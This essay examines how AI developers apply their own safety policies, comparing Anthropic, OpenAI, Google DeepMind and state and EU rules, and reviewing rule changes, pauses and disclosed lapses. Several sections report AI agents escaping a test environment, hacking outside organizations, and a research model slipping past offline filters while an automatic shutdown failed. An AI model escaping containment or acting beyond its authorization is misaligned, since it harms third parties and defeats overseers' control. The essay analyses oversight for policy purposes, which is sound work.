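Earlier versions of the policy worked more like a fixed rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels." Each capability level required a set of safeguards, and Anthropic was supposed to pause if it reached a level before the safeguards were ready.

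Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy kept the safeguards already in use but dropped the commitment to pause. Some stronger safeguards, such as security that could stop a foreign government from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. The earlier policy set a rule with a narrow exception. Now, if Anthropic wants to go ahead with a model it considers dangerous, its main obligation is to explain why in a Risk Report.

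Anthropic had already widened the exception. Williams and Freund explain that the first version of its policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so if any rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

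Anthropic's old policy called for strong future safeguards by default but let the company lower them if rivals were careless. Its current policy sets a weaker default, which Anthropic promises to strengthen if its rivals are careful or far behind.

### The case for the change

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argued that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. It added that if Anthropic paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

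Anthropic also found the thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. It reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies could provide better evidence, but by the time they finished, more powerful models were available.

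Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, also raised a concern about honesty in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a damaging pause. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, but didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls. Loan officers at the European bank that made its credit scores final had a similar reason to change the facts behind a rejection.

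Karnofsky also offers some evidence that having to give reasons can restrain a company. Anthropic published a report on its safeguards in May 2025. When staff later considered changing a safeguard or exempting a customer from one, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This suggests that expecting to explain a decision later can influence it, even when nobody has to write down the reason beforehand. But this is Karnofsky's impression, and he favored the new system. He doesn't report how many changes staff dropped or whether those changes would have been harmful.

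### The case against

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on. Public anger was the only means of enforcing the commitments, and a company removes it by treating the anger as a reason to stop making commitments. Mowshowitz didn't think Anthropic should pause merely because it had once said it would, and he preferred an open change to a quiet breach later. But in his view the policy is now a set of intentions, and outsiders have to decide whether to trust the people who hold them.

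Anthropic disputes how firm the original promise was, because the policy always allowed revisions. Oliver Habryka, one of the critics Mowshowitz quotes, recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another of those critics, argued that Anthropic had used the commitments to recruit people worried about safety, and to promote voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that the early policy and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much more rigid than they turned out to be, and called this poor judgment. Thomas still considered the new policy better.

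Another objection applies even if nobody broke a promise. Chris Painter of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Crossing a fixed threshold provides such a moment. Williams and Freund similarly expect that a report admitting unacceptable risk while defending a release would cause less alarm than a pause. They first reacted negatively to the new policy but came to see it more favorably after studying it, particularly because the Risk Reports and published safety goals make Anthropic more transparent. But they point out that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports.

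Karnofsky's argument about honesty is persuasive, because a company that doesn't have to pause when it crosses a threshold has less reason to deny crossing it. But removing the requirement to pause solves only part of the problem. At the European bank, scrapping the cut-off would have made the officers' records more accurate, but the officers would have been no more careful about whom they lent to, because they would still have earned a fee for each loan. Anthropic likewise still has commercial reasons to release its models, so the new policy's success depends on whether critical readers of its reports can make a bad release damaging to the company.

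### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's process is closer to that of a judge who receives a recommendation. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group may, for example, recommend approving a release, running more tests or strengthening protections. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject this advice, so it can override the group in either direction. A board committee oversees these decisions.

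The framework limits this discretion by setting two levels of dangerous capability. Before release, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. Deciding whether safeguards are sufficient still requires judgment.

OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the 2025 update, OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The second version of Anthropic's policy had a similar exception, which also required a public admission. Each company would judge for itself whether the conditions applied.

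OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run, a kind of training by trial and reward, on their most advanced models. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are detailed arguments from evidence about a system's risks. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to turn the practice into rules.

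OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out different protections for each stage of a model's life: containment in isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use the model, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment after public release. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from the same month, announces that OpenAI is bringing in assessors from four outside organizations, including METR, to evaluate its models and safeguards. The arrangement includes procedures for resolving disputes and publishing findings.

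Requiring documents before training continues fits the experimental evidence better than asking for an explanation months later. Chinese judges who wrote reasons before deciding were less influenced by an irrelevant fact, though having judges wait briefly before deciding worked almost as well. The documents could still become a formality if the people writing them already know that training will continue.

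The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allows a model that has reached a critical capability level to become generally available only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. The main judgment call is therefore whether that written argument is adequate, as it is for Anthropic's Risk Reports.

### What the law requires developers to write down

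California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can seek penalties from a developer that doesn't follow its framework. A developer that can't meet its own rules therefore has a reason to rewrite them, because making an exception can break the law, while amending the framework and publishing a justification may not. The public can at least see the new text.

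New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to create and publish frameworks, as Anthropic notes. Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice to help show that they comply with its AI Act. Signatories must log how and why they change their frameworks, regularly assess whether they have followed them, and record any departures with the reasons. These records go to the EU's AI Office, so officials may learn of an exception that the public never hears about.

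Companies can keep the documents they write to comply with the law separate from their voluntary policies. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the California and EU rules, and OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. If only the compliance document counts as the framework under California law, a company could weaken its voluntary policy without having to publish a justification.

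### Comparing the rules

Most of these rules let a developer depart in either direction, but they differ in when it must explain itself and to whom:

| Use of discretion | Who decides | Direction allowed | What they must write | Who reads it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: going ahead despite risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Permissive | Why the benefits justify the risk | Staff and the public, in reports every 3 to 6 months |
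| Anthropic: departing from a safeguard in a Risk Report | Anthropic, with the Responsible Scaling Officer overseeing | Either, with an effort to avoid lasting increases in risk | Noteworthy departures and what they mean for risk | Staff and the public, usually in the next report |
| Anthropic: amending the policy | Board, after consulting the trust | Either | What changed | The public, by the day the change takes effect |
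| OpenAI: rejecting the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Leadership, overseen by a board committee | Either | Not specified in the published summary | Not specified in the published summary |
| OpenAI: relaxing requirements because of a rival | OpenAI | Permissive | An acknowledgment of the adjustment | The public, before the adjustment |
| California law: amending a framework | Developer | Either | A justification for any material change | The public, within 30 days |
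| EU code: amending a framework | Developer | Either | How and why it changed | The AI Office, after the update |
| EU code: failing to follow a framework | n/a | n/a | Each departure and the reasons for it | The AI Office, after a regular assessment |

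## How AI developers have used their discretion

AI developers have broken their own safety policies in small ways, amended them, and made hard judgment calls under them. Some of these decisions were clearly protective, such as OpenAI's training pauses in 2026. Others made a rule easier to satisfy, often by changing its wording. Too few decisions are public to show which kind is more common.

### Safeguards for Claude Opus 4

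In May 2025, Anthropic made two decisions eight days apart, an amendment that loosened its rules and a judgment call that favored caution. At the time, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the danger thresholds. A model past a threshold needed stricter safeguards, called ASL-3.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, it applied ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It hadn't established that the model had passed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make weapons such as biological ones, but it couldn't rule this out. This wasn't an override, because the policy also supported stricter safeguards for a model that might have passed a threshold, since such a model can't be considered far from it. Anthropic used its judgment in deciding that uncertain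 test results were reason enough for those safeguards.

The May 14 amendment had narrowed the security part of ASL-3. Previously, Anthropic had to defend against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Under the new text, it did not have to defend against any sophisticated or state-compromised insider. Anthropic called this "a minor revision". The timing suggests that the company was adjusting the standard to what it could deliver by the launch. Without the amendment, it would have had to delay the model or admit to an exception if it couldn't meet the old standard.

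The new safeguards also had a large gap. For eleven months from May 2025, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging.

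Anthropic later searched the transcripts with a model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Nobody seems to have chosen to leave the filters off, but the lapse left more people without the promised safeguard than most deliberate exceptions would. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in August 2026 and raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". It also warned of "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

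### Whether AI had doubled the pace of research

Anthropic's most disputed judgment call concerns its AI research threshold, and in particular whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. The company's stated position changed during 2026:

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI makes research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| August | Private version of the report | Probably just under twice as fast, but plausibly more |
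| Early November | Share prospectus | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | Safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model doesn't meet the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| November 10 | Amended prospectus | It has met the threshold, based on expected progress |

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the last two positions are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. The policy's words "observe or expect" allow Anthropic to declare the threshold crossed before it has proof. The November declaration was therefore a protective judgment call, and the "not yet" in August was a permissive one.

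The evaluation organization METR had access to internal data from August 12 to October 29. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had by mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording may have been accurate, but it left out Anthropic's own doubts about whether it had crossed the threshold.

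METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had also criticized the previous report, from February. It questioned how far Anthropic could rely on survey answers, and objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before AI could fully automate it.

It's unclear from the evidence when Anthropic crossed the threshold. METR's main analysis found that scores on a combined benchmark had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the METR team, also drawing on other evidence, estimated that the pace had about doubled, but said a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. A slow period before October 2025 may also have made the speedup look larger.

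On November 6, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Anthropic announced its decision four days later. The outside scrutiny may have hastened the decision, but Anthropic had said before METR published anything that it might soon meet the threshold.

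Readers also can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's verdict. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other companies speed up. That is a real danger if the threshold is meant to warn about faster AI research.

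### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some training in August 2026 after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after it decided on August 7 that a coming model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at that level even during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it tested its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold.

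OpenAI made a protective judgment call when it acted on preliminary evidence that Astra "may" be at the Critical level. The framework was also outdated. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting it and that most of the text dated from 2023.

Anthropic argued at the time that its guardrails prevented behavior that might call for a pause. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) notes that by late September Anthropic had admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations. This weakens the argument that Anthropic had no need to pause, though it doesn't prove that it should have.

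OpenAI paused again after September 20, when an internal research model found a gap in the filters that were meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. The second pause was broader, covering training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools. OpenAI said it would resume after checking its fixes and testing its defenses by attacking them. It also abandoned training the model involved and planned to start again with better alignment.

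The escape shows how a safeguard can fail even after the hard decisions have been made. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. Under the procedure OpenAI had described in August, staff who received a top-priority alert were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert was top-priority, they stopped the run about two hours late.

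The pause ended on October 1. In November OpenAI reported that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

During the September pause, OpenAI also held back a version of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Associated Press that this version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. This was another protective judgment call, but outsiders can learn little from Jain's phrase about what the model would have had to do to pass.

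### Permissive decisions and the companies' explanations

In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its first policy. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic said that the delay had produced better tests and that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six.

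Anthropic also raised one of its weapons thresholds in May 2026. The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons had covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the danger it was worried about. In its August report, the company concluded that its models might give dangerous groups significant help but didn't meet the new threshold.

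The models might well have crossed the threshold under its old wording. But the change had limited practical effect, because under Anthropic's current policy, crossing this threshold means extending existing protections to more uses and advising governments, not withholding the model. As of August, Anthropic's trustees hadn't used their new power to request an outside review of the report.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers covered by its Preparedness Framework, saying it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior and product use instead. One critic quoted by Fortune (2025) accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" but welcomed the updated framework as a whole. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe thought that persuasion might now count as a broader social or regulatory issue. The removal was a permissive amendment,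 even if the rules for model behavior and product use work well, because the framework's thresholds no longer apply to persuasion.

A company can also decide that a promise doesn't apply. Google and OpenAI both pledged in 2023 to publish safety reports on significant new models. In spring 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before publishing its safety report, explaining that the release was experimental. OpenAI published no report for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Each company interpreted the pledge itself, and both interpretations are plausible.

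### Why nobody can calculate an override rate

An override rate can be calculated for a bail tool because the tool makes a recommendation for every defendant, but an AI safety policy often doesn't produce a recommendation separate from the decision. At Anthropic, the same two officers judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and decide whether to go ahead, so there is no separate recommendation for them to override. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does make recommendations to the company's leaders, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how often the leaders reject them.

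It is also unclear what counts as one case. Anthropic's missing filters could count as one faulty setting, eleven months of noncompliance or 133 million unprotected exchanges. A decision not to pause may leave no record. Amending a rule can also keep later departures from counting as overrides. After Anthropic doubled its testing interval, a test that was three days late under the old rule would have been almost three months early.

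The known cases are probably a biased sample. Companies have good reason to keep quiet about waiving a safeguard, whereas a pause makes them look responsible and is hard to hide from staff. Accidents bias the sample the other way, because companies have to explain them. Journalists and former employees also look for broken promises, mostly at the best-known developers. Companies sometimes publish embarrassing failures, as Anthropic did with its filters, but outsiders can't estimate how many remain unpublished.

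### How far the evidence from other fields applies

Research on courts and probation often finds that overrides make predictions worse, but it is a poor guide to overrides by AI developers. It compares people with a score that researchers have tested against thousands of outcomes, and the thresholds in AI safety policies haven't been tested that way. A developer who departs from a threshold is overriding a judgment that colleagues made earlier, when they knew less about the model.

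Developers also can't learn much from a clean record. Suppose a company makes 20 permissive releases, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of no catastrophe is 82% (0.99<sup>20</sup>). If the risk were ten times lower, the chance would be 98%. Twenty uneventful releases therefore barely help distinguish a reckless company from a careful one. Smaller incidents such as the September escape are more informative because they happen often enough to learn from.

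The findings about blame may apply in reverse to AI developers because, unlike bail judges, they earn money from a release and lose it through delay. Suppose a catastrophic release is 1,000 times as bad for society as a needless delay. The company should then delay any model with more than about a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, according to the break-even formula. If the company bears all the harm from a delay but only 2% of the harm from a catastrophe, its own threshold is 1 in 21, or about 4.8%, so it would release models almost 50 times as risky as society should accept.

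Public incidents can temporarily change that calculation. OpenAI paused both times after its AI agents had broken out of their limits. Similarly, some bail judges detained more people after a defendant they had seen was arrested for a violent crime. But OpenAI had a better reason for its added caution, because it had learned about flaws in its own systems, while the judges were reacting to a different defendant.

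The bank evidence applies best to AI developers because, like them, the loan officers who altered applications to get them past the cut-off gained from permissive decisions. A developer could similarly bias an estimate or redraw a threshold. But researchers detected the loan officers' behavior from patterns in thousands of applications, and a single estimate of 1.97 against a threshold of 2 could come from either wishful thinking or an honest calculation.

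Required reasons probably work differently at an AI company. The effort of picking a reason was enough to stop many casual changes to sales forecasts, but companies never release a model casually, and writing a few pages is a tiny burden compared with a delay. A written reason is more likely to matter because of who reads it than because of the effort it takes. The experiments also tested individuals, mostly on decisions that took minutes. A release can involve hundreds of people over several months, and nobody seems to have tested how a required reason affects a group like that.

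### Which tested features the cases had

METR came closest to being a reader outside the decision when it reviewed Anthropic. It had private data and could publish an unwelcome conclusion, though it couldn't block anything. OpenAI explained its pauses to the public, but mainly after they had begun. Anthropic also had its model Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of the August report. The review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but didn't take the time to address them fully in the report.

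The public record rarely shows whether managers wrote down their reason before deciding, since a company can announce a decision weeks after making it. The safety documents that OpenAI proposed in September would at least come before training continues.

When nobody gave a justification, the antibiotic trial's screen defaulted to noting its absence in the patient's chart. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a stronger default by requiring the stricter safeguards unless the model was clearly far from the thresholds. OpenAI's alert procedure defaulted to stopping, but the automatic stop failed in September.

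Neither company appears to publish a list of its protective and permissive departures, of the kind US regulators once told banks to keep. Even a short list would show whether most departures favor release.

Anthropic followed up best when it searched the contractor transcripts and corrected its February rating. The search could reveal past misuse, but not what would have happened if a skilled attacker had taken one of the contractor jobs.

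### When judgment caught what the tests had missed

The best evidence that discretion can beat a fixed rule comes from an OpenAI model that was built to work on its own for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that, during limited internal use, staff had seen unwanted behavior that its existing deployment tests hadn't captured. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on that behavior, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring.

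A rule approving any model that passed the existing tests would have left this one running. The staff had private information and used it to choose the option that took the company longer.

A broader rule, such as one suspending any model after an unauthorized action, might have worked as well. But someone would have had to foresee which actions to list, and the people who designed the tests hadn't. Staff also noticed the problem only because OpenAI had restricted and monitored the model's use from the start.
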